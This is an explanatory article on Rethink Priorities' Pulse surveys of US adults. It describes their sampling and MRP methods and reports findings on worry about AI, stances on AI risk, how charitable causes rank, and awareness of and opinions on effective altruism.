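# Pulse: Rethink Priorities' survey of US attitudes to AI risk and effective altruism

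## What is Pulse, and how does it produce its estimates?

Pulse is a repeated online survey of adults in the United States. Rethink Priorities, a non-profit think tank founded in 2018, runs it to find out what the public thinks about charity, artificial intelligence and effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Jamie Elsey analyses the data and writes the reports, and David Moss, the organisation's principal research director, edits and reviews them. Rethink Priorities has published two rounds, or waves. It surveyed 4,890 people between July and September 2024 for Wave 1, and about 5,600 people between February and April 2025 for Wave 2.

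AI takes up only a small part of the questionnaire. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on Wave 1, also covers ten cause areas (broad problems that charity can address, such as cancer research or AI risk), awareness of EA and of people and organisations connected with it, donations over the past year, views on giving away 10% of one's income, and guesses at where one's income ranks in the world. Wave 2 added questions on giving after the US government's cuts to foreign aid and on messages that might encourage donations to animal welfare, according to the overview in Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*. In one question on AI, respondents say how much they worry in their daily lives about its effects on themselves and on society, choosing from five answers that range from "Not at all" to "Nearly all the time". They also rate a handful of stances, short statements of a view on AI,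 from -3 (disagree) to +3 (agree).

Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for Wave 1. It has some stake in the findings because it also funds work on AI safety and is one of the organisations that Pulse asks people whether they recognise. Rethink Priorities discloses the grant in a methods statement that follows the items proposed by the American Association for Public Opinion Research. It also publishes the questionnaire, so readers can check the wording for bias.

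### The plan and the two waves

Pulse started in July 2024. Its charts of worry about AI begin in April 2023 because they include results from two separate Rethink Priorities polls, from April and June 2023, which asked the same worry question alongside others on AI policy and the risk of extinction.

The plan for Pulse is older than either poll. In September 2022, *Announcing EA Pulse, large monthly US surveys on EA* (Moss and Elsey, 2022) described a monthly survey of several thousand people, with a trial period of twelve months. The FTX Future Fund was to pay for it. The fund was a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, publicly promoted effective altruism. FTX collapsed that November, and the grant was lost. A year after the first announcement, Moss and Elsey (2023) reported in *Re-announcing Pulse* that they had found other funding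 for one year and would run the survey quarterly to make the money last. They also noted that Pulse had not been running during the FTX crisis, when a large-scale measure of attitudes to EA would have been most useful, or during the rise of public interest in AI risk in 2023. They had only some pre-test data on both.

Pulse did not keep to its quarterly schedule either. Pilot interviews for Wave 1 began on July 18, 2024, more than ten months after the second announcement, and the main survey ran from July 25 to September 16. Wave 2 followed about five months later. In a comment on *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), Moss wrote that monthly waves would have made it possible to track reactions to particular events, such as the release of a new language model, and that quarterly waves would make this less feasible. With half a year between waves, dozens of events could explain any change in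 attitudes.

After Wave 1, the team said it planned to repeat Pulse at least three more times in the US, but only one repeat has appeared. In September 2025, Elsey and Moss (2025) still expected a third wave later that year, in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*. Two months later, Davis and colleagues (2025) listed Wave 2 among the survey team's achievements in *Rethink Priorities*, a review of the year and appeal for funds. They named several projects for 2026, but not Wave 3. The organisation was still publishing Wave 2 results in January 2026, and no results from a third wave had been found by early December 2026. There is also no evidence of a wave before 2024. A reader who greeted the 2024 results with "Good to see Pulse is back!" was most likely thinking of the project announced in 2022, which was never fielded.

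### Recruiting and screening respondents

Rethink Priorities bought its Wave 1 sample from CloudResearch, a company that supplies survey respondents from opt-in online panels. Members of these panels signed up to take surveys, rather than being picked at random from the population as in a probability sample. The textbook margin of error assumes random selection, but nobody knows what chance any given American had of being asked through an opt-in panel.

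Several precautions reduce the problem. Panel members did not learn the survey's subject until they had entered it, so people with a special interest in philanthropy had no particular reason to choose it. Rethink Priorities also gave CloudResearch quotas, which are target numbers for each kind of respondent. The quotas for age, sex, race and ethnicity, household income, region and education followed the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the quota for party identification followed Gallup polling. Quotas prevent large imbalances in the sample but leave smaller ones to be corrected statistically. The survey was in English only, which excluded adults who could not comfortably answer in it.

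The team screened respondents in three stages. Of the 8,034 people who entered Wave 1, 2,407 failed basic attention checks or dropped out, which left 5,627. Software that looks for bots, duplicate entries and signs of fraud cut the number to 5,207. The team then removed another 317 people for implausible patterns of answers, which left 4,890. A single error was not enough for removal at this stage. Some of the 317 had repeatedly failed to tick items that nearly everyone recognises, and others had repeatedly claimed to know things the researchers had made up, such as "Globally Neutral Advocacy".

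About 39% of those who entered are therefore missing from the results. Losing most of them probably improves the data, since careless answers add noise. The first stage is harder to judge, because the published figure combines people who failed a check with people who quit. If some quit because the subject bored them, the results still have some of the bias that concealing the topic was meant to prevent.

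### From the sample to the population

To turn these answers into estimates for all US adults, Rethink Priorities mainly uses multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). The method models answers by demographic group, then weights the groups by their census shares. In the regression step, a statistical model learns from the sample how an answer varies with age, education, income and so on. In the poststratification step, the analysts use the model to predict the answer of every demographic group in the country and add up the predictions in proportion to the size of each group:

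population estimate = Σ (Nⱼ / N) × θⱼ

Here θⱼ is the modelled answer for group j, Nⱼ is the number of adults in that group, and N is the number of adults in the population.

In a hypothetical example, 70% of a sample has a university degree, compared with 40% of the population, and the model estimates that 30% of graduates and 50% of everyone else are worried. The raw sample would give 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 50, or 36% worried, while using the population's shares gives 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50, or 42%. The six-point gap comes entirely from having too many graduates in the sample.

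With two groups, ordinary weighting would do the same job. The multilevel model is useful when there are many groups. If age, education and income had just five brackets each, crossing them with two sexes, fifty states and the District of Columbia would make 12,750 groups, far more than there are respondents, even before adding race or party. Most groups would be empty or contain only one or two people. A multilevel model handles this by moving the estimate for a small group toward what the answers of similar people in other groups would predict, and it makes a larger adjustment when the group has fewer respondents. As a result, it tends to make an unusual small group look more ordinary than it is.

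The Wave 1 model used these predictors:

- state or district, and census region
- age bracket, completed education and household income bracket
- sex and racial identification
- party identification
- the Republican share of the state's or district's vote in the 2020 presidential election
- two interactions, sex with race and education with age, which allow (for instance) education to matter more at one age than at another

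The Census Bureau's survey shows how many adults fall into each combination of the personal characteristics except party identification, which it does not ask about. Party matters because Democrats and Republicans answer several of Pulse's questions quite differently, and a sample with the right mix of ages and incomes can still have the wrong mix of parties. So the team built a second model, which predicts party from demographics, and used it to split each census group. If a group makes up 1% of adults and the model predicts that 45% of it are Democrats, then Democrats in that group count for 0.45% of the population. The team used a distribution of likely party shares for each group instead of a single figure, so the final estimate reflects uncertainty about the split. Any error in the party model would also affect the estimate.

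Each estimate comes with a 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that holds 95% of the probability under the model. For some analyses, including the comparisons between charitable causes, Rethink Priorities used raking, a simpler technique that adjusts respondents' weights until the sample's totals match the population's on each characteristic. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) lists essentially the same demographic adjustments, including political party.

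### Probability of superiority

Most Pulse answers are ordered categories, such as worrying "A fair amount" or "A lot", with no defined distance between them. The reports therefore compare two waves using the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly drawn answer from one wave is higher than a randomly drawn answer from the other, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

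The published percentages for the AI worry question are enough to calculate one. In the table below, the fourth column shows the share of Wave 1 respondents who gave each answer, multiplied by the share of April 2023 respondents who gave a lower answer. The last column shows the product of the two surveys' shares for the same answer. April's figure for "Nearly all the time" was below 1%, so the table uses 1%.

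| Answer | April 2023 (%) | Wave 1, 2024 (%) | Pairs with Wave 1 higher (%) | Pairs tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27 | 19 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Only a little bit | 44 | 41 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| A fair amount | 21 | 27 | 19.2 | 5.7 |
| A lot | 7 | 11 | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| Nearly all the time | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 100 | 101 | 43.3 | 29.6 |

For example, the row for "A fair amount" pairs the 27% who chose it in Wave 1 with the 71% who chose something lower in April 2023, and 0.27 × 0.71 is 19.2%. The Wave 1 column adds up to 101% because of rounding, so the totals need dividing by 1.01. After this correction, the Wave 1 answer is higher in about 43% of random pairs, tied in 29%, and lower in 28%. Adding half of the ties to the 43% gives 0.58, the value Elsey and Moss published for this comparison. They found 0.56 for the comparison with June 2023.

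The 0.58 comes from comparing answers given by different people, so it is not the share of Americans who became more worried. If someone in Ohio worried a little in 2023 and someone in Texas worried a lot in 2024, neither of them need have changed their mind. The figure also includes half-credit for ties, and in the worked example the later answer is higher in only 43% of random pairs. For both reasons, the Wave 2 report's reading of its own figures does not follow. Elsey and Moss found values of 0.59 and 0.57 against the two 2023 polls, and took them to mean that between 57% and 59% of adults would report more worry in 2025 than they would have two years earlier.

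Pulse cannot show how many people changed, because each wave surveys a new sample. The percentages set only loose bounds. If the same people had answered both times, the shift in the table could have come from about 12% of them moving up the scale while everyone else stayed put, or from as many as 68% moving up while most of the others moved down. The figure of 0.58 describes a modest upward shift in the population's answers as a whole.

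The reports also use a within-subjects version, which compares two ratings by the same person. For example, Rethink Priorities estimates that around 75% of adults would rate cancer research as more important than farmed animal welfare. Each respondent rated both causes, so describing this figure as a share of people is much closer to accurate.

### What the adjustments cannot correct

The argument for MRP is its track record. Rethink Priorities points out that researchers widely use the method to make accurate predictions of opinion and voting from unrepresentative samples, and cites work by Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman on forecasting elections from such polls. Election forecasts can be checked against the vote count, but there is no equivalent count for worry about AI, so this success is encouraging for Pulse without being a direct check on it. The Wave 1 report does compare one of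 its estimates with outside data. It estimated that 54% of adults would say they had given to charity in the past year, the same figure that the polling company YouGov found for 2022. But YouGov also draws on an opt-in panel, and a bias common to such panels would push both numbers in the same direction.

Rethink Priorities warns that its estimates are less certain than their calculated margins of error suggest, because people who join survey panels may differ from the rest of the population in ways that neither weighting nor poststratification captures. For example, someone who takes paid surveys online is presumably at ease with computers, and may use AI more, or worry more about competing with it, than a neighbour of the same age, education, income and party. MRP corrects the balance between groups, but it assumes that panel members within each group resemble everyone else in it.

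In the two-group example above, suppose panel members are ten points less worried than other people in both groups, so the true shares are about 40% and 60%. The true population share is then 52%, but MRP still returns 42%. A larger sample would narrow the interval around that estimate but wouldn't correct the error.

Differences between the panel and the public distort trends less than levels. If panel members are always ten points less worried than the public, the error cancels when one wave is subtracted from another. But it cancels only if the difference stays constant, and CloudResearch draws respondents from more than one source, so the mix could change between waves without outsiders noticing.

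One alternative is a panel whose members were recruited at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys on such a panel, with 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Under simple random sampling, 1,320 people would give a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points on an evenly split question, and 4,890 people about 1.4. Pulse's larger sample allows finer breakdowns by group, but how its respondents came to be in the sample is unknown. For a figure such as the share of Americans who never worry about AI, agreement with a randomly recruited panel would be better evidence than a few thousand more opt-in answers.

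Automated respondents are a newer threat, especially to panels that pay people to fill in forms unobserved. Attention checks and invented items work well against bored humans and simple scripts, but a program built on a current language model can process the question, so it is much better able to pass the check and to deny having heard of a made-up term. Wave 1 did use bot detection, but Rethink Priorities gives only a combined figure of 420 people removed as bots, duplicates or fraud, and doesn't estimate how many automated entries got through. Such entries would distort small categories most. If 5% of a sample were machines choosing at random among the five answers on worry, they alone would put 1% of the sample in "Nearly all the time", a third of the 3% that Wave 1 found there.

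## Has the American public become more worried about AI?

Americans reported somewhat more worry about AI in 2024 and 2025 than in the spring of 2023, though most still said they worried little. Rethink Priorities has asked US adults four times how much they worry about AI in their daily lives. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the answers from April 2023, and *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports those from June. The other two sets come from Pulse.

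| Answer | April 2023 (%) | June 2023 (%) | Wave 1, 2024 (%) | Wave 2, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27 | 24 | 19 | 19 |
| Only a little bit | 44 | 44 | 41 | 37 |
| A fair amount | 21 | 24 | 27 | 29 |
| A lot, or nearly all the time | 8 | 8 | 14 | 15 |

June's "Only a little bit" figure and the last-row figures for June and Wave 2 were calculated by subtracting the published figures from 100%, so they could be off by a percentage point.

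Elsey and Moss estimate that the probability of superiority of Wave 2 was 0.59 over April 2023, 0.57 over June 2023, and only 0.51 over Wave 1, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.52 for the Wave 1 comparison. The probability for June 2023 over April 2023 was 0.52, and its uncertainty range was consistent with no change. Most of the rise therefore occurred in the fourteen months between June 2023 and Wave 1.

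Rethink Priorities also changed its source of respondents in those months. Both 2023 polls used Prolific, while Wave 1 used CloudResearch, which is also an opt-in panel. If CloudResearch's panel members worry more than Prolific's for reasons that age, income, party and the other adjustments miss, the switch produced some of the rise. In June 2023 Elsey and Moss checked one way an online panel might be unusual by reweighting the sample by how often people use the internet, and the estimates hardly changed. The 2023 polls were also about AI, whereas Pulse is mostly about charity. But the many questions about human extinction in the 2023 polls seem more likely to have raised reported worry than lowered it, so the change of topic probably doesn't explain the higher figures in Pulse.

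The surveys did not ask people why they worried more. Elsey and Moss suggested that media coverage of the risks and wider use of tools such as ChatGPT had made people think about the risks more. In a comment on the Wave 1 results, Moss recalled the reasons people gave in June 2023 for agreeing that AI carries a risk of extinction. Some mentioned warnings from "tech experts", some had seen *Terminator*, and others felt that AI was learning faster than people could handle. Those answers explain why people held that view in 2023, but not why worry has increased since.

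### The suspected plateau

After Wave 2, Elsey and Moss thought worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI and powerful language models. They wrote that Wave 3, which has yet to appear, would allow a more convincing test, and that a major event involving AI could still change the figures.

The share of US adults who worried at least "A fair amount" about AI rose from 32% in June 2023 to about 40% in Wave 1 and 44% in Wave 2, or roughly half a percentage point a month over both periods. The evidence for a plateau was weak to begin with, because the midpoints of the two waves were only about seven months apart. The share who don't worry at all did stop changing, at 19%.

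The probability of superiority uses the whole scale, and on that measure the rise slowed. If the earlier pace had continued, Wave 2 would have scored about 0.53 against Wave 1, just above the top of the published interval. But the change of panel may have inflated the earlier pace. A single jump caused by switching panels, followed by slow growth, would look the same as a rise that had levelled off.

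Three other series of surveys continue into 2026. The longest is Pew Research Center's, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, with results reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The third series, the National AI Opinion Monitor, tracks feelings about AI, including anger. Its latest results are in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

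| Series | Measure | Respondents | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | Randomly recruited panel | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | Randomly recruited panel | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | Opt-in sample with quotas | 19% (late 2024), 30% (summer 2026) |

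Unlike the later versions, Pew's 2021 question opened with a description of AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks (Pew Research Center 2026, list of questions and results), so the 2021 result is only loosely comparable. But the large jump in concern, 14 points between December 2022 and early August 2023, was measured with the same wording both times.

The 2023 polls fall in the middle of that jump, so some of the rise that Rethink Priorities found by Wave 1 may have happened within two months of its June poll. Pew found no increase from August 2023 to August 2024. This could be evidence against the rise that Pulse found, since Pew's sampling is better and its panel stayed the same. It could also reflect the difference between the questions. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give Pew the same answer in 2024, even if they had come to worry about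 AI more often.

Pew's totals have changed little in three years, but opinion has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Gallup also found more worry among adults under 30, with the share who thought AI did more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

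Gallup's totals fell and then recovered, which suggests that opinion had not settled. Answers to other questions have also become more negative. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that a growing number of people see AI as doing more harm than good in their daily lives. Rutgers' figure for anger rose by more than half, although its surveys, like Pulse, are weakened by an opt-in sample. Half of Rutgers' respondents described themselves as worried in 2026, but this can't be compared directly with Pulse's result because Pulse asked how often people worried and Rutgers did not.

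None of the three series measures daily worry, so none can replace Wave 3, but they make a lasting plateau look doubtful. If Rethink Priorities had run Wave 3 in 2025 as planned, it might well have found little change. A survey in the second half of 2026 would be more likely to find an increase, especially among young adults.

### Which views of AI do people agree with?

Ratings of the stances on AI hardly changed between the waves. About half the Wave 2 sample (2,818 respondents) rated the stances from -3 to +3. The descriptions below are based on Rethink Priorities' summaries of the statements.

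| Stance | Content | Mean, Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Ethics" | Issues such as algorithmic bias and violations of privacy are a concern | 1.4 |
| "AI poses significant danger" | Advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity, which calls for research, regulation or even a pause | 1.2 |
| "Ethics over speculation" | Ethical issues such as bias and privacy should get more attention than speculative harms | 1.0 |
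| "AI acceleration" | Development should go as fast as possible to gain the benefits, rather than focusing on risks | -0.3 |

"AI acceleration" was slightly more popular than in Wave 1, but Elsey and Moss still expected over two-thirds of adults to rate each of the other stances above it. Several of the statements make more than one claim, but respondents could give each statement only one rating. For example, a person could agree that AI is dangerous and want more research, but oppose a pause.

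Rethink Priorities added a second version of the ethics stance in Wave 2 because the first had forced a comparison. In Wave 1, everyone who rated the stance saw "Ethics over speculation", which ranks everyday harms above speculative ones. People who agreed with it also tended to agree that AI endangers humanity, although its wording would suggest the reverse. The rank correlation between the two stances was 0.49, where 1 means that two sets of ratings put people in exactly the same order and 0 means no relation. "AI acceleration" was negatively correlated with both the danger stance (-0.34) and the ethics stance (-0.18). In Wave 2, half of the 2,818 respondents saw the old version and half saw the simpler "Ethics". The simpler version got more agreement, and its correlation with the danger stance was higher.

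Elsey and Moss concluded that the public worries about both catastrophe and everyday harms from AI. Specialists in AI ethics and in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) have sometimes disparaged each other's work, but most Americans appear not to share their disagreement.

Another possible explanation is that people agree with any statement that sounds cautious. Respondents weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read, since those who gave the danger stance high ratings tended to give acceleration low ones. But "AI acceleration" is the only incautious statement in the set, so people who reacted only to a statement's tone would produce the same pattern of correlations as people with a considered view on each risk.

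The gap of 0.4 between the two versions in the split sample suggests that some respondents noticed the slight to "speculative" harms and objected to it, rather than responding only to a cautious tone. But "Ethics over speculation" still averaged 1.0. People who refused to rank the two kinds of harm should have been lukewarm about a statement that ranks them, so many respondents either do put everyday harms first or paid little attention to the comparison.

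The April 2023 poll provides further evidence of general caution. Older adults were the most supportive of pausing some AI research, yet they were less likely than young people to think AI would surpass human intelligence or cause extinction. Women were also more supportive of a pause than men, but more sceptical that AI would overtake people. Beliefs about catastrophe can't account for these differences. Elsey and Moss warned at the time that questions on such an unfamiliar subject might elicit "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot.

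Neither wave included a reversed statement, which would be a fairly simple test. A third group could rate the claim that catastrophic risks deserve more attention than bias and privacy. If they agreed with it as strongly as others agree with "Ethics over speculation", then the rankings in both statements would clearly have little effect on people's answers.

The finding that Americans accept that AI poses both existential risks and risks such as job loss is fairly secure, but the idea that they care about both equally has little support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least. In April 2023, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it, and worry was less strongly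 linked to expecting extinction within fifty years. Elsey and Moss thought that losing a job might be easier to imagine than the end of humanity, but also that the question on harm might capture every kind of concern.

### Why so many people see danger but seldom worry

In Wave 2, 56% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all, while average agreement that it poses a significant danger was well above neutral. These results are compatible because the first question is about how often AI comes to mind and the second is about whether people judge it to be dangerous.

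Elsey and Moss designed the worry question with this difference in mind. Shortly before their April 2023 poll, YouGov had found that 18% of Americans were "very concerned" and another 28% "somewhat concerned" that AI might end the human race. Elsey and Moss pointed out that respondents could have meant that extinction was likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they felt anxious about it. Readers might therefore take the result to mean that nearly half the country was actively distressed. Elsey and Moss hoped to distinguish people's anxiety from their beliefs about the risk by asking separately about worry in daily life and the likelihood of extinction.

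The June 2023 poll asked about a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% of adults agreed with it, and 68% worried about AI at most a little. Since those shares add up to 127%, at least 27% of adults agreed with the statement without worrying much about AI.

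A poll of voters by The Argument, an American magazine, found a similar gap. Only 6% counted AI among their two most important issues, while a quarter thought AI could cause human extinction but didn't put it in their top two.

It is harder to say whether 56% is a high or low share of people to seldom worry about AI. Elsey and Moss noted in 2023 that they had no comparable figures for other subjects. If most people also worry only a little about war or climate change from day to day, the low level of worry about AI mainly reflects how rarely people dwell on public problems.

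### Differences between groups

Women worried more than men in Wave 2. They also agreed more with the cautious stances and liked acceleration less, as they had in Wave 1. People with lower household incomes worried more than those with higher incomes, whereas in April 2023 Elsey and Moss found little variation between groups and, if anything, slightly more worry as income rose.

Age matters more for the stances. Older adults, especially those over 65, agreed most with the cautious statements and were most opposed to acceleration. Every age group leaned against acceleration in Wave 1, but in Wave 2 adults aged 18 to 24 slightly favoured it on average. Pew found that concern among adults under 30 rose in 2025 and again in 2026, which suggests that this shift was either short-lived or a quirk of a small subgroup.

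The Wave 2 report's summary lists White adults among the groups that worry more about AI, but its main text lists non-white adults instead. The main text is very likely correct, because it also reports that Asian American adults worry more than White adults, and describes this as surprising given that Asian Americans were also slightly in favour of acceleration. In Wave 1, White adults were the most opposed to acceleration and the only racial group that reliably rated the danger stance above the ethics stance, so the people who judge AI most harshly are not always those who worry about it most often. Support for the ethics stance was similar across racial groups, even though Black, Hispanic and Asian American adults might have more to fear from biased algorithms.

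In Wave 2, Democrats worried more than Republicans, with Independents in between, and agreement with the cautious stances followed the same order. Independents viewed acceleration as negatively as Democrats did. Party differences may have changed since then. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, while the national figure stayed at about 46%.

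## How does AI risk rank among causes, and how well known is effective altruism?

Americans rate AI risk as important, but on average they rate at least five of the nine other causes in Pulse higher. The others are cancer research, mental health, civil rights, nuclear weapons, global health and development, pandemic preparedness, existential risk, climate change and farmed animal welfare. Pulse includes a short description or example of each cause.

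Rethink Priorities randomly assigns each respondent one of two questions. One group rates how important each cause is, out of 10. The other rates how strongly they support or oppose donors giving money to each cause, from -3 to +3. In Wave 2, 2,773 people answered the importance question and 2,835 answered the donation question. The questions are separate because someone can think a problem is important without thinking charity is the way to deal with it. Asking each person only one question also prevents them from adjusting their second set of answers to match their first.

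### Where AI risk ranks

Wave 2 respondents rated cancer research most important, with an average of 8.9, followed by mental health at 8.6 and civil rights and nuclear weapons, both at 8.3. Farmed animal welfare and climate change came last, both at 7.4. AI risk and existential risk ranked between sixth and eighth, alongside pandemic preparedness, with averages between 7.4 and 8.3.

Only 1.5 points separate the highest-rated cause from the lowest, so a cause can rank low and still have a high rating. Respondents rated each cause separately, so a high rating for one did not limit their ratings for the others. By contrast, when The Argument made voters pick just two issues, only 6% included AI. Small gaps between averages can still reflect fairly consistent preferences. In Wave 1, for example, Elsey and Moss estimated that about 69% of adults would support donations to cancer research more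 strongly than donations to global health and development.

People involved in EA rank the causes very differently. Mental health ranked second among the public but got the fewest top or near-top ratings (19%) in a 2024 survey of the EA community, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. This is partly because the two groups are judging different things. Advocates of EA usually argue that cancer already gets a lot of money, so an extra dollar may do more good elsewhere, not that cancer is unimportant. Pulse has no question about where extra money would do more good.

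Climate change ranks low because the parties disagree about it. In Wave 1, Democrats gave it an average of 8.7 and Republicans 5.8, whereas Democrats, Republicans and Independents all rated cancer research between 8.9 and 9.0. Ratings of AI risk, like those of cancer research, differed little between the parties. Jacomassi notes in *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* that they were still fairly even in Wave 2. The parties did differ somewhat on the worry question and the stances.

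### Importance and donations

Causes rated as more important mostly got more support for donations. Cancer research (2.4) and mental health (2.2) led again, but nuclear weapons fell from the top four for importance to the bottom for donations, level with AI risk at 1.1. After Wave 1, Rethink Priorities suggested that people may think a donation is unlikely to prevent nuclear war. After Wave 2, it put more weight on the possibility that people don't know there is anything to donate to, although some philanthropic organisations look for ways to reduce nuclear risk.

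Neither wave asked respondents for their reasons, and the question wording allows another explanation. The importance question begins by mentioning governments, charities, companies and individuals, while the donation question is only about charitable donors. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons are a job for governments would rate them high on the first and low on the second.

The same reasoning could apply to AI risk, though less strongly. In Wave 1, farmed animal welfare was rated below every other cause on importance but slightly above AI risk on donations. Still, AI risk's average donation rating of 1.1 is on the supportive side of a scale where 0 is neutral, so people are lukewarm about such donations rather than opposed.

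### How descriptions affect the ratings

A cause's rating depends partly on how the survey describes it. One reader asked why mental health rated so far above global health, and Elsey replied that domestic concerns probably explained much of the gap. The survey's description of mental health mentioned improving access to care in the US.

Rethink Priorities tested the effect of wording in a pilot experiment with about 1,400 US adults. Each person saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause, without its name, and rated how much they liked a movement that promoted giving resources to it. The moderate description of AI risk was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the more controversial one mentioned human extinction. Controversial wording generally lowered the ratings. The drop was large for factory farming and for digital sentience (the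 welfare of AI systems that might be conscious), but climate change and pandemic preparedness were rated equally well with either wording. The effect on AI risk seems to have been in between.

In another of the pilots, about 1,200 UK adults rated "AI safety" among the most likeable of a set of causes and ideas, above climate change action and EA itself. Forecasters on Manifold, a prediction market, had given a 72% chance that "effective giving" would rate higher than "AI safety". The country, question and competing items all differed from Pulse's, so the two results don't conflict. But AI's rank among causes depends on what it is called and which other items it is compared with.

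### Stability between the waves

Between Wave 1 and Wave 2, Donald Trump won the presidential election and his administration made large cuts to USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency. No cause showed a reliable change on either question. In the order of importance, only civil rights and nuclear weapons switched places, with civil rights now just ahead and both still at about 8.3. Global health and development fell the most, by 0.25 points among Republicans and 0.11 among Independents, but its overall fall was not statistically significant.

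Wave 2 began only weeks after the inauguration, so people had little time to react to the cuts. The averages could also be stable because most people think almost any good cause deserves about an 8, rather than because they hold firm views on each one.

The rating of AI risk has no equivalent from 2023, so it can't show whether the cause gained importance as worry about AI rose. It also dates from early 2025, and people may well consider AI risk more important now. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll that asked a different question found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

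### How many people have heard of effective altruism?

Pulse measures awareness of effective altruism at three levels, because many people claim to know terms they have never encountered. Respondents first tick the terms they recognize in a list that includes "Effective Altruism". Those who tick it are asked whether they have at least a basic understanding of it, and those who say yes have to write a short explanation.

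An explanation reaches the permissive level if it alludes to some of EA's core ideas. It reaches the stringent level if it refers unambiguously to at least one of them, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person associated with the movement. The permissive figure includes everyone who reached the stringent level. In Wave 1, a trained coder and the language model Claude Sonnet each graded the explanations by the same criteria, and the team reassessed any disagreements. Copied definitions didn't count.

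The results were almost the same in both waves:

- 12% of adults would claim to have heard of EA.
- 1% to 2% reach the permissive level.
- About 1% or fewer reach the stringent level.

The list included an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", as a check. Even after people who repeatedly made false claims were screened out, 8% claimed to have heard of it. Only 5% claimed to have heard of "longtermism", the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. In a report on an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities attributed most false claims to people who find a term familiar, aren't sure, and don't want to look ignorant. Subtracting the 8% from the 12% for EA would not give a reliable figure, because the two terms may attract false claims at different rates.

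However, the written test could be too strict. Most people who have heard of EA will have come across it only briefly, and some may be unable to explain it or may not bother to. The true figure could therefore be somewhat above 2%, but it is very unlikely to be near 12%.

Awareness of effective altruism (EA) was highest among people aged roughly 25 to 45 and rose with education and income. In Wave 2, men were two to three times as likely as women to know of EA. The collapse of FTX does not appear to have made EA better known, since the Wave 1 figures were similar to those from Rethink Priorities' earlier surveys.

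### What do people think of it?

Very few respondents know enough about EA to have an informed opinion. In Wave 1, 39 people reached the stringent level and another 34 reached only the permissive one. Even in a random sample, a percentage based on 39 people would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stringent level | 51% positive, 38% negative | 65–70% positive, 20–28% negative |
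| Permissive level | 70% positive, 22% negative | 65–70% positive, 20–28% negative |
| Had not heard of EA, read a description | 64% positive, 9% negative | 57% positive, 7% negative |

Positive opinion at the stringent level rose by at least 14 points, but Elsey and Moss found no reliable change. By their test, if opinion hadn't changed, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 55% of the time.

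An anonymous reader of the Wave 1 results asked why the team had not pointed out that people seemed to like EA less the more they knew about it. Moss replied that the levels measure how confident the team is that someone has encountered EA, not how much the person knows about it. A detailed answer that was plainly wrong about EA could still count as stringent. The two groups also overlap and are very small. Anyone who linked EA to FTX automatically reached the stringent level, which skewed that group toward people who had heard about the scandal. Nine respondents mentioned FTX in their explanations, and all nine had a negative opinion of EA.

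Moss's reply accounts for much of the gap but perhaps not all of it. The published percentages imply about 15 negative opinions among the 39 people at the stringent level, and only about one among the 34 at the permissive level alone. Without the nine who mentioned FTX, about six of the remaining 30 would be negative, or 20%, which is still well above one in 34. One possible reason is that some people passed the permissive test by guessing a vague meaning from the words "effective" and "altruism". They would probably guess something pleasant and say they liked it. With numbers this small, though, the remaining gap could also be chance.

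In Wave 2, people who had heard of FTX rated EA lower on average than those who hadn't (4.4 versus 5.6 at the stringent level, and 4.5 versus 5.5 at the permissive level). Most people at the permissive level with a negative view of EA had heard of FTX. Elsey warned in a comment that this doesn't mean learning about FTX would turn people who like EA against it, because some critics may only have heard of EA through the scandal. The Wave 1 report raised the opposite possibility, that some people already disliked EA and found FTX a convenient example.

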